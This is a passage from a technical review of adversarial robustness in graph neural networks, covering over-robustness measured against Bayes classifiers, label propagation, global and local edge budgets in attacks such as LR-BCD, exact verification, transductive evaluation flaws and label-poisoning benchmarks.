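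Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the conventional ranking of models largely matched the one based on the Bayes classifier, and under Nettack only models with nearly equal scores changed places. SGA, a somewhat weaker attack than Nettack, did alter the ranking. On real graphs, where the Bayes classifier is unknown, a researcher who attacks each model as strongly as possible can therefore place some trust in the resulting ranking, though the finding comes from two-class random graphs. It also applies only to the ranking, since a ninth of the GCN's robustness under Nettack was still unjustified at $K = 0.5$.

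### Papers with one link on Cora-ML

Gosch and colleagues could not compute the over-robust share on real graphs because they had no reference classifier for them. Instead, they counted how many links to a single wrong class a GCN tolerates on Cora-ML, in an inductive test with most papers labelled. They linked each correctly classified target to the most similar papers of one wrong class, adding up to 128 links until the prediction changed, and repeated this for every wrong class.

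Predictions for papers with one link withstood a median of more than ten added links, and most predictions stayed the same after several times as many edits as the paper had links. The published distributions appear to use whichever wrong class required the most links, so other classes may have needed fewer. With only 20 labelled papers per class, averages calculated the same way were even higher. Predictions for papers with one link withstood more than 40 added links on average on Cora-ML, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, and most PubMed predictions seemed to remain unchanged at the limit of 128.

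These numbers suggest over-robustness because ten links are a lot of evidence for such a paper. On the CSBM graphs with $K$ up to 3, changing a node's most likely class took, on average, no more edits than the node had links. If the rough seven-class estimate for Cora also fits Cora-ML, a paper's one original link and its words together count for about two links in favour of its class. Ten links to one other subject should then easily outweigh them.

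The argument does not amount to a measurement. Some papers have far more distinctive words than average, and the added neighbours are the ones most like the target, so they may themselves be borderline between two subjects. Gosch and colleagues conjecture over-robustness only for the most robust quarter of predictions at each degree. They attribute the GCN's well-known vulnerability to the least robust quarter, so both faults can occur in one model on one graph.

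### Label propagation as a remedy

Label propagation gives a GNN something it otherwise lacks when it classifies a new paper, the known labels of other papers. Each node holds a score for every class, and the method repeats the update

$$F^{t} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,Y,$$

where $F^t$ contains the scores after $t$ rounds and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. A labelled node's row in $Y$ has a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. To combine the method with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues fill the rows of unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predicted probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the neighbours count.

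A single round with a plain average shows the effect. Let $\alpha = 0.7$, and suppose a GNN always gives the target's old class a probability of 0.9, whatever the attacker adds. The target has one neighbour, labelled with the old class, and the attacker links the target to nodes labelled with another class.

| Links added | Share of neighbours in the old class | Score of the old class | Score of the new class |
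|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

After two additions, the old class is still slightly ahead. The third addition changes the correct answer, but the GNN's prediction does not change at any point.

The next table shows how label propagation changed the results on the CSBM graphs at $K = 0.5$. Each cell gives the percentage without label propagation, then with it.

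| Model | Accuracy | Over-robust share, weak attack | Over-robust share, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 → 86.1 | 30.3 → 20.9 | 11.4 → 3.6 |
| APPNP | 76.7 → 86.3 | 30.1 → 22.0 | 10.1 → 5.6 |
| GAT | 77.6 → 86.7 | 29.2 → 20.5 | 15.1 → 6.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.6 → 86.4 | 32.3 → 21.2 | 17.7 → 7.4 |
| Network that ignores links | 57.2 → 88.8 | 35.6 → 14.8 | 26.4 → 6.9 |

Accuracy rose as over-robustness fell, so much of the over-robustness probably came from missing information. The results of the attack with random links also suggest this. That attack did not choose neighbours that looked like the target, but the GCN's over-robust share was still 29.2 per cent, because at $K = 0.5$ a neighbour's features are only weakly related to its class. Label propagation alone reached 89.2 per cent accuracy, with an over-robust share of 13.7 per cent under the weak attack.

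Label propagation has this benefit only when the links matter. Gosch and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, but at $K = 3$ the GCN's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 93.2 per cent. When the links mattered, label propagation also often made models more robust to edits that preserved the class. Under Nettack, the most robust model by that measure was the network that ignores links, combined with label propagation.

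On the real citation networks, adding label propagation to a GCN reduced the number of edits it withstood. When most papers had labels, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point; on Cora-ML it fell from 87.1 to 86.7 per cent. With only 20 labels per class, label propagation alone was 15.1 per cent accurate, no better than chance. Adding it to the GCN still reduced the GCN's extreme robustness and kept its accuracy, because with few labels to spread it mostly smooths the GCN's own predictions. Gosch and colleagues take the reduction as strong evidence of less over-robustness. It is weaker evidence than the results on random graphs, because the real networks have no reference for when a prediction should change, so some of the lost robustness could have been justified.

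### When accuracy and robustness do not conflict

Many researchers believe that a classifier must give up some accuracy to become robust. Gosch and colleagues proved that this need not happen when robustness takes changes of class into account. They consider a classifier that minimises

$$\mathcal L(f) + \lambda\left[\lambda_1 \mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g) + \lambda_2 \mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g)\right].$$

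The first term is the probability of misclassifying a new node. The other two are the probabilities that an attacker can find an adversarial or an over-robust example there, and the constants, none of them negative, weight the terms. The theorem has three main premises:

- the reference $g$ is Bayes-optimal;
- the set of classifiers to choose from contains a Bayes-optimal one;
- one new node joins a fully labelled graph.

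It also assumes that exact ties between classes have probability zero. Under these conditions, every classifier that minimises the sum is Bayes-optimal, whatever the weights.

Without ties, a Bayes-optimal classifier makes the same predictions as $g$, so it has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples and both robustness terms are zero. Any classifier that differs from it with positive probability makes more ordinary errors, and its robustness terms cannot be negative, so its total is higher. The proof applies when the random process could have produced every graph within the attacker's reach. This condition holds for edits at the new node in a CSBM, where any pattern of links has some chance of occurring.

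The result depends as much on the definition of robustness as on the premises. Suggala and colleagues showed that the conventional definition gives the same guarantee if the Bayes-optimal answer never changes within the attacker's budget, but can fail to otherwise. On the CSBM graphs, even small budgets allow an attacker to change the Bayes-optimal answer for many targets.

If the reference classifier is not Bayes-optimal, as on Cora, the conflict can return. According to Suggala and colleagues, a small $\lambda$ then leads to a classifier close to the Bayes-optimal one, and a large $\lambda$ leads to one close to the reference.

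The premise about the set of classifiers is the hardest for GNNs to meet. The Bayes classifier in the theorem uses the labels of the existing nodes. An ordinary GNN does not take these labels as input, so in general it cannot represent that classifier. Baranwal and colleagues studied large, sparse graphs and proved that a suitably designed message-passing network can represent the best classifier that does not use the neighbours' labels. A version of the theorem might therefore hold without those labels, but their network is not a GCN, and being able to represent a classifier does not guarantee that training will find it.

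In *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023) derived an algorithm for graphs in which only some nodes have labels. It passes probabilities between nodes and also estimates the class means. They conjectured that no practical algorithm does better on large graphs, and existing GNNs were considerably less accurate. The theorem does not establish whether such GNNs could gain accuracy and robustness together or would have to trade one for the other.

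When several unlabelled nodes arrive at once, each node's class is evidence about the others, and an attacker can spread one budget over all of them. The proof doesn't cover this case, though nobody has shown that a conflict must occur there.

The ordinary error term is also needed. A two-class classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer has zero for both robustness terms, but its accuracy at $K = 1$ would be 8.3 per cent.

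### Ignoring suspicious links on purpose

A robust model should ignore suspicious links when an attacker controls the links but not the account, at least where such tampering is common. If someone attaches fake friends to an honest account, the platform wants the model to keep its original prediction.

It fails when the attacker controls the account. Gosch and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over a social-media account with a clean history and tries to misuse it undetected. The new links are real evidence about who is running the account, and a model that still classifies the account as honest helps the attacker. They therefore recommend label propagation as a defence against such takeovers. They also warn that edits that exploit over-robustness are probably harder to notice than earlier attacks, which makes sense if the attacker picks new contacts who resemble the old ones.

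A GCN's averaging step cannot judge whether a link is genuine, so when a GCN keeps its prediction, the reason is not that it detected false links. It treats a paper that acquires ten real links to another subject the same as one that acquires ten false ones. A model that first removes implausible edges, for instance with a learned edge scorer, more plausibly ignores them for a reason. The over-robust share cannot distinguish the two models, since both keep the old prediction. A fairer test would use two groups of nodes with similar numbers of links to each class, one group altered by an attacker and the other grown naturally. To the extent that the graph contains information that distinguishes the groups, a useful filter would keep the old class in the first and predict the new one in the second, while a merely insensitive model would predict the old class in both.

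## Global and local limits on edge changes

A model can be over-robust only if the perturbation set contains graphs in which the target's class has changed. Tighter limits on the attacker would remove many of those graphs, but a global budget is a poor way to impose such limits. It caps edits across the whole graph, but a node's class depends mostly on the few links around it, and the attacker can concentrate the edits there.

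### What 5 per cent means on Cora-ML

An edge budget can be ambiguous because the adjacency matrix of an undirected graph records every link twice, once in each direction. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) equates a 5 per cent budget on Cora-ML with 798 edge changes, against an average of 5.68 links per paper. The graph's largest connected component has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, so a budget of 5 per cent of the links would be 399 changes. The figure of 798 is 5 per cent of the nonzero matrix entries. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) and *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) avoid the ambiguity by writing the limit as $\lVert A' - A\rVert_0 \le 2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the number of links changed.

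The corrected figure of 399 edits is still 70 times the average degree. Replacing both links of a two-link paper with links to papers on another subject takes four edits, so 399 edits could replace the neighbourhoods of 99 such papers. Additions alone could affect more papers, because a link between two targets on different subjects misleads the classifier about both. The attacker could give 266 papers three new links each. If those papers started with two links, their new neighbours would outnumber the old ones. A test set containing a tenth of the graph has 281 papers, so the attack could reach nearly all of them.

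Some studies take the percentage of a smaller total. In their experiments, Gosch and colleagues use half the combined degree of the targets. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of edges that touch a target. Its attack evolves a population of candidate edits by selection and recombination. The table shows how many edge changes a 5 per cent limit allows on Cora-ML if the targets are 281 typical papers.

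| 5 per cent of | Edits allowed |
|---|---|
| all links in the graph | 399 |
| links that touch a target | about 76 |
| half the targets' combined degree | about 40 |

Two studies that both report a 5 per cent budget may therefore differ tenfold in what they allow.

Even under the smallest of these definitions, an attacker without local limits concentrates its edits. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with budgets of 10 and 25 per cent and counted the changed edges at each node that the attack caused the model to misclassify. Many of these nodes had more changed edges than original edges, though the paper calls them a majority in one place and a notable number in another. Attacks on a single node seldom change many more edges than the node's degree, so the global attacks had been allowing edits that the older single-target studies would have ruled out.

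### Enforcing both limits at once

To prevent this, Gosch and colleagues developed LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent), the first attack on many nodes at once to stay within both a global and a local budget. It modifies PR-BCD, which has only a global budget.

PR-BCD gives every candidate edit a weight between 0 and 1. In each round it picks a random block of node pairs, 500,000 on most graphs, and uses gradients to raise the weights of edits that increase the model's error. It then reduces the weights until their sum fits the budget, a step called projection. After several hundred rounds it treats the weights as probabilities and samples the actual edits.

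An exact projection with a separate limit at every node would take a great deal of computation, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule. It goes through the candidate edits in descending order of weight and accepts each one only if enough remains in the global budget and in the local budgets of both endpoints. Each accepted edit reduces all three budgets by its weight during the search and by 1 in the final selection.

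Suppose papers A, B, C and D each have a local budget of 1, and the global budget is 2. The final selection is from four possible new links.

| Candidate | Weight | Decision | Global budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | accept | 1 |
| A–C | 0.8 | reject, A has no budget left | 1 |
| B–D | 0.7 | reject, B has no budget left | 1 |
| C–D | 0.3 | accept | 0 |

With the global budget alone, the attacker would take A–B and A–C, and both edits would fall on A. The local limits spread the edits over all four papers. Because LR-BCD chooses edits greedily, it can miss stronger attacks that its limits allow. In this example, A–C and B–D together satisfy every limit and have a total weight of 1.5, but LR-BCD picks A–B first and ends up with a total of 1.2.

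The local limit has to count edits, not the net change in degree. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe their local constraint as a cap on how far a node's degree may rise. Taken literally, this would let an attacker replace a node's neighbourhood without using any of the limit, for example by deleting two links and adding two others. The formula that Gosch and colleagues print for their perturbation set has the same problem, because additions and deletions cancel in its sum, but their algorithm avoids it by counting every edit towards the limits of both endpoints.

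### Accuracy with and without local limits

Gosch and colleagues set each node's local budget at half its degree, rounded down, and tested models on nodes withheld from training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a standard GCN. "Both" means the attacker obeyed the global and local limits, and "global" means the attacker obeyed only the global limit.

| Graph | No attack | 10%, both | 10%, global | 25%, both | 25%, global |
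|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Cora | 79.9 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 20.1 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 6.9 |

At a 25 per cent budget, removing the local limits lowered the GCN's accuracy by another 10.5 percentage points on Cora-ML, 13.5 on PubMed and 8.9 on Squirrel. At 5 per cent on Cora-ML, accuracy was nearly the same with local limits (66.0 per cent) as without them (66.2 per cent), probably because an attacker with 40 edits and 281 targets can find enough papers that need only one edit to be misclassified. With about 200 edits at 25 per cent, the attacker caused errors on roughly 125 papers without local limits and 96 with them, judging by the accuracy figures.

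Measured vulnerability therefore depends heavily on which edits the attacker is allowed to make. The local rule excludes some edits that leave the correct class unchanged, so the gap does not measure the share of attacks that changed the correct class. For example, a paper with two links cannot gain two more to its own subject, though these would only strengthen its label. A paper with eight links to its own subject cannot gain five to another, though it would still have more links to its own. Some of the extra errors on Cora-ML surely follow a real change in the evidence, but counting them requires a reference classifier. On Squirrel, where links are weak evidence of class, more of the gap is probably real brittleness.

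Part of any gap can also come from the attacks themselves. Every graph that satisfies both limits also satisfies the global one, so the best attack under the global limit alone does at least as much damage as the best attack under both. Yet on Cora-ML with a 25 per cent budget, GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, scored 27.1 per cent under LR-BCD and 33.1 per cent under PR-BCD. PR-BCD must have missed attacks that were at least 6 points stronger. The GCN result looks sounder, because Gosch and colleagues also ran LR-BCD on Cora-ML without its local budgets, and it did about as much damage as PR-BCD.

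An attacker does not need to concentrate edits on a few nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues counted how often each attack changed more edges at a node than half its degree when nothing enforced that limit. Their evolutionary attack exceeded the limit less often than PR-BCD and still lowered accuracy further. They also built a version that obeys the limit, and it consistently beat LR-BCD.

### What a model learns from the perturbation set

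The choice of limits matters even more in adversarial training, where each round attacks the model and trains it on the altered graph with the original labels. If the attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods in a citation graph, the model is repeatedly trained on papers that are labelled with one subject but linked only to papers on another, and the easiest way to fit these examples is to stop relying on links.

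Gosch and colleagues could watch this happen because they used a model, GPRGNN, that learns how much to rely on each distance in the graph. It computes

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, L^k H\Big),$$

where $H$ is the output of a plain neural network applied to each node's features, and $L$ is the normalised adjacency matrix of a GCN. The weight $\gamma_0$ applies to the node's own features, $\gamma_1$ to an average over its neighbours, and so on outwards. On Karate Club, a small friendship network, training without local limits produced a model that almost ignored the graph. With local limits, the model became robust and still drew on neighbouring nodes.

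The same training on four citation networks left sizeable weights only at $k = 0$, $k = 2$ and, to a lesser extent, $k = 4$. Gosch and colleagues interpret the even terms mainly as a node's own information, which travels to a neighbour and back. This is only partly right, because if every paper had three links, only a quarter of the weight in $L^2$ would fall on the paper itself and the rest on other papers. The accuracy figures show that these models used links. On Cora-ML, the accuracy of the model trained without local limits fell from 82.5 to 69.0 per cent when PR-BCD edited the graph at a 25 per cent budget, whereas a model that ignored links would have lost no accuracy.

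The next table compares GPRGNN after the two kinds of training, both at a 20 per cent budget. The attacks use 25 per cent.

| Graph | Limits in training | No attack | Attack with both limits | Attack with global limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | both | 83.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| | global | 82.5 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| Cora | both | 82.4 | 70.0 | 60.9 |
| | global | 79.9 | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| Citeseer | both | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
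| | global | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |
| PubMed | both | 80.5 | 74.7 | 59.9 |
| | global | 80.4 | 76.3 | 68.8 |

Gosch and colleagues point to Citeseer, where each model did best against the kind of attack it had trained on. On the other three graphs, training without local limits gave slightly better results even against the locally limited attack. These differences are about 2 points, no larger than the uncertainty in the averages, but they give no sign that local limits improve the score. One would expect this if the conventional score rewards a model for responding less to links, whether or not it should respond to them. The case for local limits in training must rest on the weights the model learns and on its accuracy without an attack, which was higher with local limits on all four graphs, though by only 0.1 points on PubMed.

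### Half the degree as a local budget

The half-degree rule is easy to apply, but rounding down gives a paper with one link a budget of zero. The attacker cannot remove that link or add another, even when targeting a different paper. On ogbn-arxiv, where Gosch and colleagues used a quarter of the degree, every paper with up to three links has a budget of zero. There is a good reason to protect these papers, since one edit changes more of the evidence for them than for other nodes. But the evaluation then never tests how a model handles a direct edit to them. An attacker can still affect the model's predictions for them by editing their neighbours.

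For papers with more links, the rule does not guarantee that the class survives. In a two-class graph where links mostly join members of the same class, let a node have $s$ links to its own class and $t$ to the other. Its own class leads by $s - t$, and each well-chosen edit reduces the lead by one. If the node has an even number of links, the lead after a full local budget is

$$(s - t) - \frac{s+t}{2} = \frac{s - 3t}{2}.$$

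The links still favour the old class only if more than three quarters of them led to it originally.

| Links to own class | Links to other class | Local budget | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Features can change the outcome in either direction, as they did in the random graphs. Under the rule, a paper is fairly safe if it clearly belongs to one subject but not if it already spans two. The rule also allows many changes to hubs. An attacker can change 50 links of a paper that has 100, which an observer might well notice.

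Gosch and colleagues say that no clear strategy exists for choosing the best local budget, and they leave the choice to experts on each application. A budget based on how a node's links divide among classes would track the node's class more closely than one based on the number of links, but it would need labels that are often missing.

### The fewest edits that change a prediction

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, object to fixing the budget in advance at all. If it is too small for a node, the attack fails and reveals only that the node needs more edits. If it is too large, the attacker makes changes that it did not need, and the attack becomes easier to notice. They instead look for the smallest set of changes $\delta_v$ to the target's own links that satisfies

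$$p_{y_v} - \max_{c \ne y_v} p_c < 0,$$

where $p_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$ and $y_v$ is the correct class. They define the node's robustness as the size of that set.

The MiBTack attack alternates between searching for the most damaging edits within the current budget and adjusting that budget, lowering it if the prediction changed and raising it if not. The budget settles around the point where the prediction flips. On four data sets and three kinds of GNN, the attack caused an error at every target.

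With no upper limit on edits, an attacker could change even the Bayes classifier's prediction at almost every node of a random graph, so a success rate of 100 per cent is not very informative here. The number of edits each node needed is more useful. If a paper has eight links to its own subject, a prediction that changes after one edit suggests the classifier is brittle, while one that changes only after eight could easily reflect a change in the paper's true class. Minimum budgets are therefore most informative when compared with the minimum number of edits needed to change a reference classifier's prediction at the same node. The over-robust share is based on this comparison.

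The measured minimum number of edits also depends on the attack. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh and colleagues allowed up to ten edits per target on Cora-ML. PR-BCD failed to change the prediction at 16 targets and their own attack failed at only two, although PR-BCD did better when one edit was enough. Ten edits were therefore enough for at least 14 of the targets where PR-BCD failed.

### Budgets in exact verification

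Verifiers avoid this dependence by checking every graph within the limits, and recent ones accept global and local limits together. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* reports tests at six pairs of global and local budgets, from (1, 1) to (5, 5). The pair (5, 1) allows five edits but only one at any node, so at least four must affect the target indirectly, while (5, 5) allows all five at the target. A local limit also makes verification easier, because a node's other links are fixed once its budget is used up.

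*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses directed edges and counts each change only toward the local limit of the node that receives information along the edge. The user also lists which edges the attacker may alter. One experiment on Cora allowed any edge to be deleted and checked whether one particular other class could score higher than the predicted class.

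| Deletions allowed | Papers proved robust, out of 2,708 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,544 |
| 2 | 2,404 |
| 5 | 2,259 |
| 10 | 2,251 |
| 50 | 2,251 |

The true number of robust papers may be lower, because another class could overtake the prediction. Raising the budget from 5 to 50 made almost no difference, presumably because most papers have few links to lose. An attacker who can add links does not have this limit. Liu and colleagues tested additions too, but made only one randomly chosen missing edge per node available to the attacker, so their proofs do not cover an attacker who picks the most damaging new neighbours.

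They also give a case where limiting the number of edits is not enough, even with a budget of one. In MUTAG, a data set of molecules, adding or deleting a single bond can produce an invalid structure that a chemist would reject at once.

### Limits in attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks do not share a common limit. *Surrogate as Teacher* limits its poisoning attack, MetaDist, to 5 per cent of all edges and sets no local limit. The attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.6 to 73.8 per cent on Cora-ML and from 82.8 to 67.2 per cent on Cora. Peng and Xu attribute much of this drop to a loss function that directs edits towards nodes that the model classifies with low confidence. Many of these nodes probably had mixed evidence for their class before the attack, and if so, their correct class also takes the fewest edits to change. A local limit would not remove this problem, but it would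 stop the attacker from extensively changing their neighbourhoods.

Attacks on single nodes mostly use a fixed number of edits. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes one that flips the most damaging link and repeats this $K$ times, and the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also sets a fixed number per target. These limits don't depend on the target's degree. Mujkanovic and colleagues had earlier allowed as many edits as the target has links, which treats nodes more evenly but lets an attacker remove a paper's only link or add a second one to a paper on another subject.

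In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), the attacker adds a single node, with caps on its links and features, and must connect it to the target. The paper states no local budget for existing nodes, but each can gain at most one link and lose none. This implied limit is stricter than the half-degree rule for nodes with four or more links and looser for nodes with one.

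Among these attacks, only the one by Akhondzadeh and colleagues comes with a version that enforces a global and a degree-based local limit together.

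## What transductive testing and target choice do to measured robustness

Two studies can report different robustness for the same model even when they allow an attacker the same edits. One may test the model on papers in the citation graph used for training, and the other on papers added later. Their targets may also differ, and a paper with fifteen links is far harder to attack than a paper with one.

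### Storing the clean graph

In their work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues object to a common way of testing defences against evasion. The test is transductive: the model trains on the clean graph, the attacker then edits that graph, and the tester counts the model's errors on its unlabelled nodes. The objection has three premises:

- The defender has the links and features of every test node before the attack.
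- The test covers only those nodes.
- Between training and testing, nothing in the graph changes except what the attacker changes.

Under these conditions a defender can take any GNN $f$, store the clean graph $G$, and run $f$ on the stored copy whatever graph $\tilde G$ arrives:

$$\tilde f(\tilde G) = f(G).$$

In the five-paper example at the start, the attacker lowered A's value from 0.56 to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.4, by linking A to D. The memorising model discards the altered graph, computes 0.56 from its stored copy of the original, and classifies A correctly.

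Let $\mathcal L_{0/1}(f)$ be the number of test nodes that $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the largest number that an attacker can make it misclassify within the budget. The first proposition is that

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f) = \mathcal L_{0/1}(\tilde f) = \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f).$$

The memorising model is exactly as accurate as the original, and no attack makes it worse.

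The second proposition concerns adversarial training, the search for the model with the smallest $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$. This is normally hard because evaluating each candidate model requires finding the best attack on it. But an attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f)$ is never below $\mathcal L_{0/1}(f)$, and no model can do better under attack than the most accurate model does on the clean graph. The most accurate model reaches this bound once it has a stored copy of the clean graph, so it solves the adversarial training problem without the defender considering any attack.

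Nobody would want this defence, because a defender who knows that every change is hostile could save the predictions once and never run the model again. Gosch and colleagues make a related point, that robustness to evasion matters mainly where the data also change for legitimate reasons. If A really did cite D, the memorising model would ignore that link too, so it is also over-robust wherever the edits change a node's class.

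Neither proposition holds for new nodes. If $\mathcal I$ is the set of nodes that arrive after training, the quantity to minimise is an average over the graphs $G'$ that might arise:

$$\mathbb E_{G'}\Big[\max_{\tilde G'} \sum_{i \in \mathcal I} \ell\big(f(\tilde G')_i, y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The model has no stored copy of a paper that nobody had written yet. It has to read that paper's links from the graph it receives, which the attacker may have edited. Memory could still help a little, since a model could restore every link between two old papers if such links never change. The attacker could still edit the new papers' own links, though, and direct edits of that kind usually do the most damage.

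### How self-training passes on the clean graph

Training can give a real GNN much of the information it would have if it kept a copy of the graph. Kaidi Xu and colleagues proposed adversarial training for GNNs in 2019 and combined it with self-training. In self-training, an initial model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a class for each of the others. A second model then trains on all the nodes, using these predictions (pseudo-labels) in place of the missing labels. In a transductive test, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns the class the first model predicted for each test node on the clean graph.

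Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training by training a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training alone, with self-training alone, and with both. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training increased the gain only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. The pattern was similar for other GNNs, on Citeseer, and with a smaller training budget.

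They then trained GPRGNN, the model that learns how much to rely on each distance in the graph, in the same way. During training, the attacker could change as many edges as the graph contained. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, before and after attacks of the same size at test time. FGSM is a greedy attack that changes one edge per step.

| Graph | No attack | PGD | PR-BCD | FGSM |
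|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Cora-ML | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| Citeseer | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |

GPRGNN's accuracy barely moved, while the accuracy of a GCN with the same training fell quickly. Gosch and colleagues explain that GPRGNN can learn to behave like a plain network that uses only a paper's own words, and can memorise which pseudo-label goes with which words. Its accuracy on Cora supports this, because it is 20 points higher than the network without links achieved in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two studies divided the data differently, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless GPRGNN had learned the test papers' classes from predictions that used their clean links.

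### What remains when the test nodes are new

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all transductive. In their inductive tests, they removed a tenth of the nodes before training and added them back for evaluation. The model could still self-train on the other unlabelled nodes, but this no longer gave it predictions for the test nodes.

The next table compares the two kinds of training in this setting. It gives accuracy in per cent under LR-BCD, an attack constrained by both global and local limits, with a global budget of 25 per cent. Adversarial training used the same attack with a budget of 20 per cent.

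| Model | Training | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | normal | 47.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 52.8 |
| | self-training | 57.3 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| | self-training and adversarial | 58.3 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| GPRGNN | normal | 61.7 | 57.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| | self-training | 67.6 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 61.8 |
| | self-training and adversarial | 70.0 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 74.7 |

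Adversarial training does help on new nodes, but how much depends on the model. It added 1 to 4 points over self-training for the GCN and 2 to 13 points for GPRGNN. GPRGNN's smallest gain, on Cora, is about the size of the uncertainty in the averages. Gosch and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPRGNN's ability to adjust its weights to the attacks used in training, whereas a GCN combines neighbours in a fixed way.

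The table also shows that self-training raised the GCN's accuracy under attack by 5 to 9 points even though the test papers were absent, so leakage cannot be the only reason it helped in the transductive tests. Extra training labels seem to help in themselves, even when a model has guessed them. GPRGNN's almost constant accuracy is stronger evidence of leakage, although its training budget was five times as large in the transductive tests as in the inductive ones.

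On ogbn-arxiv, every training paper has a label, so self-training plays no part and any gain must come from adversarial training. Training GPRGNN with LR-BCD raised its accuracy under that attack by only 0.4 to 1.3 points at test budgets from 1 to 10 per cent, and lowered its clean accuracy by 1 point. Under PR-BCD, which has no local limits, the adversarially trained model did 0.6 to 1.9 points worse than the normally trained one. APPNP, which spreads predictions in a fixed way, gained up to 5.6 points under LR-BCD but lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. The advantage of a flexible model on the smaller citation networks therefore did not carry over to ogbn-arxiv.

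### Why poisoning is different

The memorisation argument does not apply to poisoning, because the model trains on the edited graph. A defender who stores that graph also stores the attacker's edits.

Zügner and colleagues had argued in 2018 that transductive node classification calls for this kind of test, because an attack on the test nodes also changes the training data. They considered it unrealistic to assume that the weights stay fixed. Their attacker therefore looks for the graph $G'$ that maximises

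$$\max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} \ln Z^*_{v,c} - \ln Z^*_{v,c_{\text{old}}},$$

where $Z^*_{v,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ for the target $v$ according to a model trained on $G'$ itself. They treated evasion, with weights learned from the original graph, as a simpler variant.

The flaw that Gosch and colleagues identified arises only when a defence that learned from the clean graph is tested transductively against an attack made after training. It makes such defences look more robust than they are. It is no reason to discount successful evasion attacks on an ordinary GCN, which has no mechanism for restoring the clean graph and whose accuracy also fell sharply in the inductive tests.

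### Evaluation choices in label poisoning

Poisoning tests can mislead in other ways. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) examined attacks that change some of the training labels but no features or links. On a version of Cora-ML small enough for them to try every possibility, changing the single most harmful label lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81 to 64 per cent.

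They found six weaknesses in earlier evaluations, most of which come from failing to do what a real defender would do.

| Earlier practice | Correction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Far more labels for validation than for training (500 against 140 on Cora-ML) | Equal numbers | Tuning becomes noisier, as it would be in practice |
| No measure of spread across data splits | Mean and standard deviation over ten splits | Readers can see how much depends on the split |
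| Undefended models only | Include models designed for wrong labels | Some of these models resist the attacks better |
| Equal numbers of labels per class | Random sampling | Optimised attacks weaken by up to 17 points |
| Default hyperparameters | Tune the model on the poisoned data | Attacks weaken, especially optimised ones |
| Clean validation labels | Let the attacker poison these too | All the attacks become stronger |

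Earlier studies had used hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate) that suited clean labels. When Lingam and colleagues tried just 20 other configurations, MG, supposedly the strongest attack, did no better than random label changes when it altered 5 or 15 per cent of the labels.

Some of the errors favoured the attacker, but a clean validation set helps the defender, because it shows when the model has begun to fit false labels. It is also unrealistic, since a defender who knew which labels were clean could train on those and ignore the rest. Correcting all the errors made LAFAK, another earlier attack, about 9 per cent less effective on Cora-ML, averaged across models.

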